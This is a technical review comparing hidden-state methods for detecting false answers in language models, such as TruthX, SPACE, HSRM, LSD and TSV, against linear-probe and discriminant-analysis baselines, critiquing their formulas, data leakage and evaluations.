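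The baselines look oddly weak, though. When Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether its own answers were true, it was right only 31% of the time on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Reversing every verdict would have given 69% there and beaten SAPLMA on all six datasets. A likely reason is that right and wrong answers were unequally common and the cut-off of 0.5 used throughout didn't suit every method. Reporting AUROC would have removed the dependence on the cut-off.

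The same network trained only with cross-entropy averaged 63%, so the contrastive loss seems to have added 16 points. This gain is surprisingly large, because cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss have the same optimum under the conditions that Graf and colleagues describe, and Khosla and colleagues found a gain of half a point on ImageNet. The cross-entropy network may have trained badly. It took almost 400,000 numbers as input and was only 3 points more accurate than SAPLMA, which uses a single hidden state.

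The encoder's best input varied with the task. On TriviaQA, feed-forward contributions alone gave 70% accuracy and attention contributions 50%. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, attention gave 73% and feed-forward 62%. This fits the common view that feed-forward blocks help recall facts and attention blocks gather information from the text.

Beigi and colleagues also tested InternalInspector on answers supplied by HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers, dialogue replies and summaries with false versions. After training on 30% of the data, InternalInspector reached 65% to 69% accuracy on the rest. None of the other methods exceeded 57%. When they trained it on different types of question-answering task from the one tested, its accuracy was 54% to 62%.

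They also offer a theoretical argument that internal states contain information about correctness beyond what the question and answer reveal. With $C$ for correctness, $\Theta$ for the internal states, $X$ for the question and $Y$ for the answer, they derive

$$I(C;\Theta\mid X,Y)\ \ge\ \Delta-\epsilon$$

$\Delta$ is how much more information about the right answer $\Theta$ gives than $Y$, given $X$. $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains once we know the question, the model's answer and whether it was correct. The bound is useful only if $\Delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$. But a frozen model computes its internal states from the question, so $\Theta$ adds no information for someone who knows $X$ and the model's weights. $\Delta$ then can't be positive, and the inequality shows only that information is never negative.

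### What TruthX adds by editing the model

Some researchers use contrastive training to edit a model's internal states and test whether the learned signal influences its answers. Marks and Tegmark did this with their mean-difference direction.

Zhang, Yu and Feng published TruthX in 2024. It splits a model's internal states into two learned vectors, one in a "semantic space" for meaning and one in a "truthful space", where contrastive training separates true answers from false ones. As the model generates text, TruthX shifts the truthful vector towards those of true answers and uses that shift to edit the internal states, without changing the model's weights. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) describes TruthX as both probing and editing the internal representation.

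TruthX edits only ten of the 64 attention and feed-forward modules in a 32-layer model, choosing those from which a probe can best predict truth, according to *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024). Hu and colleagues used the same rule to choose which modules to fine-tune, a process that changes the model's weights. The rule helped fine-tuning very little. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite popular misconceptions, tuning the ten selected modules gave 51.3% accuracy in choosing the best supplied answer, compared with 50.3% for tuning all layers.

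*Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares TruthX with the paper's own system, SPACE, and with inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI is an earlier editing method that uses linear probes to choose attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. All scores below are percentages for Llama-2 7B Chat.

| Method | Chooses the best supplied answer | Own answers judged true | Own answers judged informative | Discourse test |
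|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 33.9 | 66.9 | 86.1 | 17.4 |
| ITI | 33.9 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 14.8 |
| TruthX | 50.2 | 70.8 | 89.7 | 5.8 |
| SPACE | 53.0 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 26.1 |

The first three columns come from TruthfulQA. Two fine-tuned language models judged the model's own answers. The discourse test measures whether the model can identify how parts of a text relate to each other.

TruthX raised accuracy on supplied answers by 16 points, but the share of the model's own answers judged true rose by only 4 points. Evidently, an edit can change which prepared answer the model selects without changing much of what it writes. The same gap between supplied answers and the model's own complicates detection.

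The edit also lowered the discourse score by two-thirds, almost entirely because the score on counterfactual questions dropped from 27.1% to 9.6%. TruthX therefore changes more than truthfulness. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, who had an interest in showing the trade-off, but they also reported the gain on TruthfulQA in the same comparison.

Editing hidden states along the learned direction shows that the direction is connected to the model's output, which a correlation with labels can't establish. But a strong enough edit may affect the output in ways that don't occur in normal use, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when nobody edits it. It also doesn't show whether the direction represents truth or a style that goes with it, such as caution about popular beliefs.

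### SPACE trains probes in pairs

Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to reduce factual errors without making the model less faithful, by which they mean worse at following the text or the user's intent. For both TruthfulQA and the discourse data, SPACE runs the model on each question twice, once with a supplied correct answer and once with a supplied hallucinated one, and records the activity at every attention head.

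Small probes at each head then turn these recordings into feature vectors. The contrastive loss is binary cross-entropy on pairs of vectors, without a margin, and uses their dot product to estimate the probability that the pair is "true". SPACE keeps the heads that are most useful for both factuality and faithfulness, builds a direction for each one, and adds these directions to the model's internal states during generation.

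Several of the printed formulas don't match the text. A second loss term is supposed to keep the probes at right angles, so that each one measures something different. It adds up $\sigma(\theta_i\cdot\theta_j)$ over pairs of probes. A perpendicular pair contributes 0.5, but the contribution keeps falling as the dot product becomes negative, so minimising the term pushes probes towards opposite directions. Two opposite probes measure the same thing with the sign reversed. Another loss is supposed to concentrate on the hardest negative, the one closest to the anchor, but its formula selects the farthest one. The released code may differ from the printed formulas, but the formulas themselves can't explain why the method works.

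The proof that factuality and faithfulness share a region of the model's activity is also circular. It assumes that any mixture of a factual vector and a faithful vector lies in both regions, which guarantees an overlap as long as each region contains at least one vector. This assumption even implies that the two regions are identical, because a mixture can consist entirely of one of the vectors.

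The empirical results are better than this theory. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on 20% of the data and evaluated on the rest. SPACE beat the unedited model on every measure in the table above, including the discourse test, and raised Qwen2-7B's combined score for true and informative answers from 54.8 to 75.8. With Llama-2, accuracy on supplied answers again rose far more than the truthfulness of the model's own answers.

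SPACE reports no AUROC for detecting false answers. Its probes help decide which heads to edit, and its final scores also depend on the clustering, the choice of direction and the strength of the edit. The results are therefore evidence that the whole procedure can improve a model's answers, but they don't measure how well contrastive training separates true answers from false ones.

### Prototypes that choose examples for a prompt

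In *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026) use prototypes indirectly. Their method, GA-ICL, uses the language model itself as the detector, giving it two labelled examples in the prompt and asking it to judge a new text. The encoder only chooses the two examples.

The encoder has one linear layer, followed by normalisation and a ReLU. Its input is the average of the final-layer hidden states over all tokens. One training loss pulls each text's encoding towards a prototype for its class, and a second is meant to preserve the local arrangement of the data. GA-ICL then selects the examples nearest to a slowly updated copy of the prototypes and uses the same two examples for every test.

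The prototype loss seems to contain a misprint. Its original version used cosine similarity, which is high for vectors that belong together. Bodla and colleagues replaced this with Euclidean distance, which is low for such vectors, but left the signs unchanged. As written, the formula pushes each text away from its own prototype and towards the other one. Because there are only two classes, they could still separate, but each prototype would end up among texts with the opposite label.

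With GA-ICL, four of the six smaller models scored between 51% and 52% on dialogue, close to guessing. Qwen3-4B reached 72%, compared with 70% for the best alternative way of choosing examples, and Mistral-7B reached 69.6%, compared with 59.7%. On two larger models, Phi-14B and Qwen3-32B, GA-ICL beat the best alternative by 1.5 to 4.2 points on HaluEval's three tasks. These results come from single runs, and tuning can matter a great deal. One of the reported results uses a prototype size chosen in later experiments, and the default settings gave 53.0%.

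A nearest-neighbour baseline on the original hidden states shows why training a distance might help. For four of the models, its accuracy on questions and dialogue was 6% to 27%, far below guessing, probably because HaluEval contains a correct and a false version of each item. The nearest neighbour of a false answer is often the correct answer to the same question, so copying the neighbour's label gives the wrong verdict. Distance between the original hidden states mostly reflects the question, as the simple model $h=u_q\pm v+e$ predicts.

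Bodla and colleagues also found that shrinking the encoder's output improved accuracy with two of the models. They suggest that information about hallucination lies in a small part of the hidden-state space. But the evidence is indirect, because the encoder affects accuracy only through its choice of two examples. And an encoder trained with two classes needs only one dimension to separate them, regardless of how the language model arranges the information.

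For FEVER, a set of claims that evidence supports or refutes, GA-ICL's examples came from the training data and the test used separate claims. HaluEval has no such split, so the two examples came from the dataset itself and were removed before testing. The encoder may therefore have trained on the labels of test items, but this probably matters little, since the language model is given only the two examples. For the same reason, GA-ICL's accuracy is weak evidence of how cleanly the encoder separates the classes.

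### HSRM ranks a model's own solutions

Models often solve a math problem on some attempts and fail on others. One can sample several solutions and use a verifier, a separate scoring program, to choose the best. In *HSRM* (short for "hidden-state reward model"), Li and Zhu (2026) built a verifier that reads the model's hidden states instead of its text.

HSRM takes the final-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, usually marked by a line break. A two-layer transformer processes the sequence of states, and HSRM averages the outputs and converts the average to a single score $s$. The whole network has 2.1 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the language model.

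For each problem, let $P$ be the set of correct solutions and $N$ the set of incorrect ones. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

Suppose two correct solutions score 2 and 1, and an incorrect one scores 1.5. The pair with scores 2 and 1.5 is correctly ordered and contributes $\log(1+e^{-0.5})\approx0.47$. The pair with scores 1 and 1.5 contributes $\log(1+e^{0.5})\approx0.97$, so the average loss is about 0.72. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of both correct solutions relative to the incorrect one. The loss doesn't compare correct solutions with each other, so it doesn't penalize differences between their scores.

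HSRM's training is contrastive in a broad sense. It compares correct with incorrect solutions, but it doesn't pull correct ones together or give distances a meaning. HSRM can rank solutions to the same problem, but its training doesn't make scores comparable across problems, because adding 10 to every score for one problem leaves the loss unchanged. Flagging a single answer as incorrect would therefore require an additional step.

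HSRM can't reduce its loss by recognising hard problems, because it is trained to compare only solutions to the same problem. Li and Zhu train it only on problems that the language model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct. A rule-based check compares the final answer with the reference answer, and a language model rechecks the solutions that fail. This second check changed about 3% of roughly 255,000 labels, nearly all from incorrect to correct.

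Li and Zhu tested four Qwen3 models on four sets of mathematical problems. They sampled 64 solutions per training problem, then used HSRM to choose among eight solutions to each new problem. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text-only verifier with about 55 million parameters, in 15 of 16 settings. With Llama models, it beat EORM in all six comparisons.

The comparison with EORM doesn't show that hidden states contain information missing from the text. EORM is small and has to learn how to judge mathematics from the training solutions, whereas HSRM starts from representations that a large language model has already computed. In another test, a text-only network about the size of HSRM got an AUROC of 0.52 within problems, compared with 0.71 for HSRM, but Li and Zhu trained that network from scratch on solutions to a few hundred problems. A text verifier built on a language model with seven billion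 parameters roughly matched HSRM on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and did better on the harder sets. HSRM's clear advantage is that it needs about one hundred-thousandth of the large verifier's computation.

A method can also choose correct solutions often while distinguishing them poorly from incorrect ones. For Qwen3-14B on the MATH-500 problems, HSRM chose a correct solution 87.9% of the time in one experiment, but its AUROC within problems was only 0.54. Most solutions were correct, so almost any way of choosing would have done well, and choosing the shortest solution gave 87.6%. Li and Zhu compared HSRM in each of the 16 settings with whichever simple rule, such as length or probability, worked best there. HSRM was more accurate in 12 settings, tied in two and less accurate in two, with an average gain of about 0.6 points. The comparison favours the simple rules, because someone using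 them would have to choose one before knowing which worked best.

Li and Zhu also isolated the effect of the loss, using the same network and the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Problems | Loss | Correct choice among eight | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ranking | 85.9% | 0.718 |
| GSM8K | Cross-entropy | 83.9% | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 | Ranking | 66.9% | 0.620 |
| MATH-500 | Cross-entropy | 66.6% | 0.587 |

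The ranking loss added about 0.03 to the AUROC on both datasets. This gain is more believable than InternalInspector's 16 points because the ranking loss trains exactly what the test measures. But the result comes from five runs on pools the size of GSM8K or smaller, and the difference in accuracy on MATH-500 is well within the variation between runs.

Which part of the text the hidden states came from mattered more. Qwen3 has a mode in which it deliberates at length before answering. On Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses in this mode, HSRM's AUROC was 0.67 when it read the whole text and 0.88 when it read only the part after the deliberation. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the deliberation may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Reading only the later part may also leave less irrelevant material to average over.

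Among these systems, HSRM provides the strongest evidence that a small network can extract a useful signal about a model's own answers, but the comparisons don't include a linear probe on the same hidden states. A simpler network that processed each step separately and averaged the results did about as well as HSRM's transformer, which suggests a linear probe is worth trying.

### How LSD gets an AUROC of 0.96

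Mir reports a much cleaner separation for Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics (LSD), with an AUROC of 0.96. The language model is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The answers are supplied, some from TruthfulQA and others as pairs of statements such as "A triangle has three sides" and "A triangle has four sides". LSD averages GPT-2's hidden states over all tokens at each layer, maps each average to a new vector, and measures the new vector's cosine similarity to a reference vector. Mir calls this similarity "alignment with truth".

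Mir defines the "ground truth" reference vector as the output of a sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for the response itself. For the false statement that a triangle has four sides, the reference vector is therefore another numerical summary of that same statement. The comparison uses neither the correct statement nor any other fact.

With $y$ for the response, $v(y)$ for GPT-2's averaged hidden state and $E(y)$ for the output of the sentence encoder, the alignment is

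$$A(y)=\cos\big(\phi_h(v(y)),\ \phi_t(E(y))\big)$$

Both inputs come from the same text. Training adjusts the two small networks $\phi_h$ and $\phi_t$ to raise $A$ for responses labelled true and lower it for those labelled false. LSD is therefore a text classifier that outputs a cosine. Training on these labels creates the disagreement between a false response and its own summary, since there is no natural reason for the two to disagree.

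If LSD used a correct reference answer instead, it would measure how closely a response matches that answer, and it would need a reference answer for every new question. That would contradict Mir's description of LSD as a detector that needs no external knowledge.

Mir's evaluation also includes the 800 examples used for training. The combined dataset has 1,000 examples, 484 true and 516 false, split into 800 for training and 200 for validation. The results are for "1,000 samples (484 factual, 516 hallucinated)", which matches the whole dataset. The final classifier is a logistic regression on alignment and related measures, and Mir mentions cross-validation for such classifiers in one figure. But cross-validating the last step doesn't fix this if the networks that produce its inputs have already trained on the labels.

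During training, accuracy on the validation examples was about 73%. If the scores of both classes followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.96 would allow about 89% accuracy at the best cut-off. A badly chosen cut-off could partly explain the lower accuracy.

Memorisation could easily explain the difference. The reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 92% on all 1,000 examples. If LSD classified 73% of the 200 validation examples correctly, it would need about 97% on the 800 training examples to reach 92% overall. This is approximate because the two accuracies may come from different classifiers. But $\phi_h$ and $\phi_t$ have roughly 2.2 million weights between them, more than enough to fit 800 labels closely. The 73% is therefore the better estimate of accuracy on new examples, though it may be slightly high if Mir used the validation set to choose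 settings.

### The trained and untrained measures in LSD

Mir's hypothesis was that hidden states follow different paths through the layers for true and false answers. True answers should move smoothly towards the truth, and false ones should drift and change direction. LSD measures these paths in three main ways:

| Measure | True | False | Effect size | Part of the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
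| Final alignment | 0.855 | −0.285 | 2.87 | Yes |
| Average speed from layer to layer | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.01 | No |
| Consistency of direction | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.02 | No |

The effect size is the difference between the class averages divided by a typical standard deviation within the classes, and Mir counts anything above 0.8 as large. True and false answers differ greatly in alignment, which the loss trains the networks to separate, but not in speed or direction, which the loss doesn't train.

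Mir concludes that false answers move as fast as true ones but in the wrong direction relative to the truth. A simpler explanation is that training on the labels pushed the alignment scores apart and didn't affect the other measures. If the networks can memorise their training data, randomly shuffled labels could produce a similar pattern. Some other measures in the study, such as the layer at which alignment settles, also differ between the classes, but they come from the same alignment scores and so aren't independent evidence.

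The results don't support the idea of a distinct path for falsehoods. But the equal speeds don't prove that GPT-2 processes true and false answers in the same way, because LSD measures speed after $\phi_h$ has transformed the hidden states, and the transformation may have removed some difference in the original states.

The separation also appears suspiciously early. Mir reports an effect size of 2.45 at the first of 13 layers. GPT-2 has only 12 layers, so the first of the 13 is presumably the embedding lookup, before any attention or feed-forward block has run. An average of those vectors mostly reflects which words occur in the text. If the networks can separate the classes almost as well from these vectors as from later layers, most of the separation doesn't depend on GPT-2's processing of the answer.

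Mir's figures are hard to reconcile. Mir's formula gives an effect size of about 5.0 for final alignment, rather than the reported 2.87, when applied to the printed averages and standard deviations (the latter are 0.089 for true answers and 0.312 for false ones). One plot shows average alignments of roughly −0.15 for true answers and −0.20 for false ones, a gap of 0.05 instead of 1.14. The plotted and printed averages can't both describe the same trained networks on the same examples. Mir also reports more than 85% accuracy on questions from new domains, well above the 73% on validation data from familiar domains.

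A probe on GPT-2's final layer got an AUROC of 0.84 in Mir's comparison. LSD's advantage over the probe is difficult to interpret because most of the examples used to compute LSD's score came from its training data. Mir also describes a clustering method with 89% accuracy as detection without labels, although the vectors it clusters come from networks trained on labels.

### Own answers, held-out data and linear baselines

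Of these systems, only InternalInspector and HSRM have detection results for a model's own answers to questions not used in training. Neither set of results includes a comparison with a linear probe trained on truth labels.

| System | Answers | Held-out test data | Linear baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternalInspector | Own; supplied for HaluEval | Yes | Only CCS, which uses no truth labels |
| TruthX | Supplied choices and own answers, after editing | Not stated in the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues | ITI, for editing only |
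| SPACE | Supplied choices and own answers, after editing | Yes | ITI, for editing only |
| GA-ICL | Supplied | Yes for FEVER; no separate training split for HaluEval | None |
| HSRM | Own | Yes | None |
| LSD | Supplied | No for the AUROC of 0.96; yes for the 73% accuracy | A final-layer probe, type not specified |

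## Comparisons with simpler detectors

The obvious baseline for these encoders is a linear probe on the same hidden states, which trains in about a second and has few settings to choose. Some other methods need only the average and spread of each class. If one of these simpler detectors finds false answers as well as an encoder does, the encoder has rearranged the information in the hidden states without improving detection.

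### TSV adds a single vector

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, use the language model's own later layers in place of a separate encoder. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) is one trained vector $v$, as long as a hidden state. Once the model has finished an answer, they process the question and answer with $v$ added to every token's hidden state at one intermediate layer:

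$$h \leftarrow h+\lambda v$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. The detector then uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer, scaled to length 1. The model's weights stay frozen, and $v$ contains only a few thousand numbers.

Adding the same vector to every answer can separate true answers from false ones because the later transformer layers are nonlinear. The vector can therefore move a true answer and a false one differently, and it is optimized during training to move them apart. If the later layers were linear, every final hidden state would move by the same amount before scaling, and the gaps between them wouldn't change.

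The first stage trains on as few as 32 labelled answers that the model wrote itself. It applies the prototype loss described earlier to the scaled final hidden state. Training changes $v$ to raise the probability of the correct label, while each prototype is a moving average of its class. The answers form two clusters on the unit sphere. For any fixed $v$, the decision is still a logistic regression on the scaled final hidden states, so any gain over a linear probe on those states must come from the effect of $v$.

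The second stage adds answers without labels, which a deployed model produces in large numbers. TSV assigns labels to them by optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of things at the lowest total cost. With $Q_{m,c}$ for the weight that answer $m$ gives to class $c$, and $P_{m,c}$ for the detector's current probabilities, both divided by the number of answers $M$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{m,c}Q_{m,c}\log P_{m,c}-\epsilon H(Q)$$

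$H(Q)$ is the entropy of the assignment, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes the labels less definite. Every answer must have the same total weight, and each class's total must match its proportion in the labelled set.

Suppose half the labelled answers are true, and the detector gives four new answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being true. A cut-off at 0.5 would label all four true. Optimal transport has to match the proportion in the labelled answers, so it labels the first two true and the other two false. With Park and colleagues' setting of $\epsilon=0.05$, it gives each of these labels a weight above 99%.

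TSV then calculates the cross-entropy between each assigned label and the detector's probabilities, and discards the labels with the highest values. In the example, the values are 0.11, 0.22, 1.20 and 0.92. If TSV keeps the two answers with the lowest values, it drops the two that it labelled false only to satisfy the proportions. It adds the remaining answers to the labelled set and trains $v$ again.

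32 labels give only a rough estimate of the proportions of true and false answers. If half of all answers are true, the share of true answers in a random sample of 32 will typically differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points.

On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.842 with 32 labelled examples, compared with 0.855 for what they call the fully supervised upper bound. They also report a gain of 12.8% over earlier methods. The first comparison shows that a few labels can nearly match full supervision. It doesn't isolate the vector's contribution, because a linear probe could also start from 32 labels and then train on confidently labelled new answers.

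### Distances to true and false examples

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, don't train a network on the hidden states at all. Their method, PALE, prompts a language model to write a true and a false answer to each question, and filters out poor examples. It then runs the answers through the model under study and calculates an average and a covariance matrix for each class. The score of a new answer with hidden state $z$ is the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

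$$\delta=D_F(z)-D_T(z)$$

An answer 5 units from the false examples and 3 from the true ones scores 5 − 3 = 2, so it looks more like a true answer. The paper's text instead describes high scores as a sign of hallucination. This is probably a mistake in the description, since reversing a good detector's scores would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

Each class has its own covariance matrix, so PALE's boundary can be curved. To keep the estimates manageable, PALE uses only the five directions in which each class varies most. This could discard the most useful direction, because hidden states vary mainly with topic and wording. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares two ways of choosing five directions on TruthfulQA. Directions with the most variance gave an AUROC of 0.795, and directions chosen to separate the classes gave 0.926.

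Li and colleagues' headline result is that PALE was 6.55% better than a competing baseline. They tested it on the models' own answers, and counted an answer as true if its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.5. Their eleven baselines don't include a linear probe trained on the same generated answers as PALE, so the improvement could come from the training data, and a linear probe might have benefited just as much.

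When a detector represents each answer as one vector, a single wrong date in a long answer may have little effect on that vector. Token-level Mahalanobis scoring measures how far each token's hidden state lies from the average for tokens in true answers, then combines the distances, for example by averaging them or training a small regression on them. The individual distances can help locate an error, but a token may also be unusual for harmless reasons, such as being part of a rare name.

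The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of vectors, for example the hidden states of all tokens in a new answer and those in a collection of true answers. It uses a similarity function $k$, called a kernel:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The bars are averages over pairs, with $x$ and $x'$ from one set and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If $k$ is the dot product, the result is the squared distance between the averages of the two sets. A Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$, also responds to spread. The sets {−1, 1} and {0, 0} have the same average, so the dot product gives 0, but the Gaussian kernel gives about $0.57+1-1.21$, or 0.35. A detector that uses only averages can't distinguish these sets. The extra sensitivity is useful only if true and false answers differ in more than their averages.

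### How far the mean-difference direction goes

Lee and colleagues measured how much of a detector's performance comes from the difference in averages. They used the answers supplied with TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They took the last token's hidden state from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the best layer for each model and dataset. The AUROCs below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset, measured on held-out answers.

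| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction removed | 0.499 |
| Projection on the mean-difference direction | 0.834 |
| The same, plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

Projecting each answer's hidden state onto the mean-difference direction gives a single number, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.834. That direction accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states, so true and false answers can overlap in a plot and still be easy to separate. Park and colleagues motivate TSV with a plot in which ordinary final-layer states overlap and shifted ones form clusters, but the overlap doesn't show that a probe on the ordinary states would fail.

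Lee and colleagues take the 0.499 as confirmation that the mean-difference direction is necessary. However, a logistic regression would score about 0.5 here whatever else the hidden states contained. Removing the direction makes the two class averages equal. Consider a probe whose weights are all zero, so that it gives every answer the same probability $p$, the share of true answers. With $y_i=1$ for a true answer and 0 for a false one, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

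$$\sum_i (p-y_i)\,h_i = Np(1-p)(\mu_F-\mu_T)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. If the averages are equal, the gradient is zero and no other choice of weights gives a lower loss. The trained probe therefore can't rank the answers at all. On held-out answers the averages will differ slightly, which accounts for small departures from 0.5.

### Why the inverse covariance helps

Before the removal, the other directions raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952. They can help even if both classes have the same average along them.

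Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers:

$$x=\pm0.7+n,\qquad y=n+m$$

The sign is positive for true answers and negative for false ones, and $n$ and $m$ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean-difference direction is the $x$ axis. The class averages are 1.4 standard deviations apart on it, which gives an AUROC of about 0.84 if the noise is normally distributed. By itself, $y$ has an AUROC of 0.5. But it shares the noise $n$ with $x$, so subtracting half of $y$ from $x$ cancels some of it:

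$$x-\tfrac12 y=\pm0.7+\tfrac12 n-\tfrac12 m$$

The gap between the classes is still 1.4, but the standard deviation is now only 0.71, so the AUROC rises to about 0.92. On its own, $y$ has an AUROC of 0.5, even though combining it with $x$ improved the detector considerably.

Linear discriminant analysis finds this combination from the covariance matrix. In the example,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1.4\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.8\\-1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

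These weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, as in $x-\tfrac12y$. Something similar presumably happens in real hidden states, where a change of topic or wording shifts many numbers at once. The inverse covariance uses these correlations to subtract noise from the mean-difference direction.

The difficulty is estimating so many correlations. Lee and colleagues' TruthfulQA training sets contained about 3,300 answers each. With fewer answers than dimensions, the measured covariance matrix $S$ doesn't even have an inverse. Shrinkage mixes it with a much simpler matrix:

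$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\alpha)S+\alpha\,\bar s\,I$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the detector ignores all correlations and uses the mean-difference direction. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the measured correlations. This method raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap to the best linear probe.

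Lee and colleagues are less sure what explains the remaining 0.032. They suggest that the hidden states may not follow the normal distribution that discriminant analysis assumes, or that the penalty in the logistic regression suits this kind of data better. A curved boundary seems unlikely to explain it, since the network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations. This is much better evidence that true and false answers in these datasets differ mainly in their averages than the 0.499 is.

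### What this implies for a learned metric

An encoder with one linear layer, $z=Wh$, turns Euclidean distance into

$$\lVert Wh-Wh'\rVert^2=(h-h')^\top W^\top W\,(h-h')$$

The distance between two answers under a linear encoder $W$ has the same form as Mahalanobis distance, with the learned matrix $W^\top W$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$. If we compare a new answer with the two class averages, the encoder is equivalent to a linear probe with the direction $W^\top W(\mu_T-\mu_F)$. When $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$, this is discriminant analysis.

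Contrastive training can greatly improve on distances between raw hidden states just by learning which noise to ignore. Shrinkage discriminant analysis does the same with a formula and one adjustable number, while an encoder that reduces 4,096 numbers to 128 has more than half a million weights to learn from perhaps a few thousand answers. The encoder has to beat a well-regularised linear probe to show that it has learned more than which noise to ignore.

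Whitening rescales the hidden states so that every direction has the same variance, which makes Euclidean distance between the whitened states equal to Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. When Lee and colleagues whitened the states before training the logistic regression, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, because whitening magnifies directions that contain little except noise. A contrastive encoder could have a similar problem if it reduces the spread within each class by fitting chance patterns in the training set.

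A restrictive encoder might still help when labels are scarce. With 200 labelled answers or fewer, reducing the hidden states to three class-separating dimensions worked better than a full linear probe, but with 500 or more it worked worse.

### How more elaborate detectors compared

Lee and colleagues also trained several published detectors on their data, but none matched the linear probe's 0.952. CLAP, the small transformer that combines hidden states from all layers, reached 0.928, SAPLMA reached 0.919, and TSV averaged 0.710.

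TSV's score is weak evidence of how well it would work in its intended setting. Park and colleagues designed it to use a few labels and to judge answers the model generates itself, whereas the linear probe had thousands of labelled answers that were supplied to the model. Lee and colleagues warn that their results don't cast doubt on the published scores of such methods.

The comparison with CLAP is fairer, but still not quite fair, because CLAP trained on two-thirds of the data at a time and the linear probe on four-fifths. The strength of the penalty also matters. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty improved the linear probe from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain almost as large as the gap between CLAP and the linear probe.

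Lee and colleagues also built detectors to test particular ideas, such as tracking how hidden states change from layer to layer, but none beat the linear probe. One result suggests that the scores partly reflect how well each detector was fitted. A logistic regression on hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer scored 0.870, while one on the middle layer alone scored 0.941. Adding two layers can't remove information, so the larger probe must have been fitted less well.

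LayerMix was the simplest addition and the most successful. It trains a separate linear probe on each of the five best layers and averages their predictions. It reached 0.954, only 0.002 above the best single layer, but it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance because it chooses its five by cross-validation on the training data.

Model size mattered more than any of this. On TruthfulQA, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for one with 70 billion.

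### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

All of these scores are for supplied answers. Lee and colleagues also ran a small pilot on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions; 447 of the answers were true. The mean-difference direction from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. The directions for the two kinds of answers were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.095.

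This shows only that a linear probe needs to be trained on a model's own answers to work on them. Suresh and colleagues trained probes this way when they compared CLAP with a linear and a non-linear probe on the last layer, using trivia questions, search queries and multi-step reasoning questions. The AUROCs below are averages over these datasets, for detectors trained and tested on the answers to which the models assigned the highest probability. The average for Llama 3.1 8B leaves out the search queries, because the model got more than 95% of them wrong.

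| Language model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

The non-linear probe was at most 0.01 better than the linear one, and slightly worse on two models. CLAP beat the linear probe by 0.001 to 0.025, but it also used every layer. On Llama 7B, Suresh and colleagues tested a simpler way of using all the layers, which shrinks each hidden state, joins the results and applies a linear classifier. It scored 0.827 on the trivia questions and 0.870 on the search queries, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for the best version of CLAP. Attention between layers therefore did not improve on a linear combination of them for familiar kinds of questions.

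These results fit those of Lee and colleagues better than the headline comparison suggests. In their study, too, CLAP beat a linear probe on the last layer, by 0.928 to 0.918. The probes that beat CLAP either used a better layer or averaged predictions from several layers.

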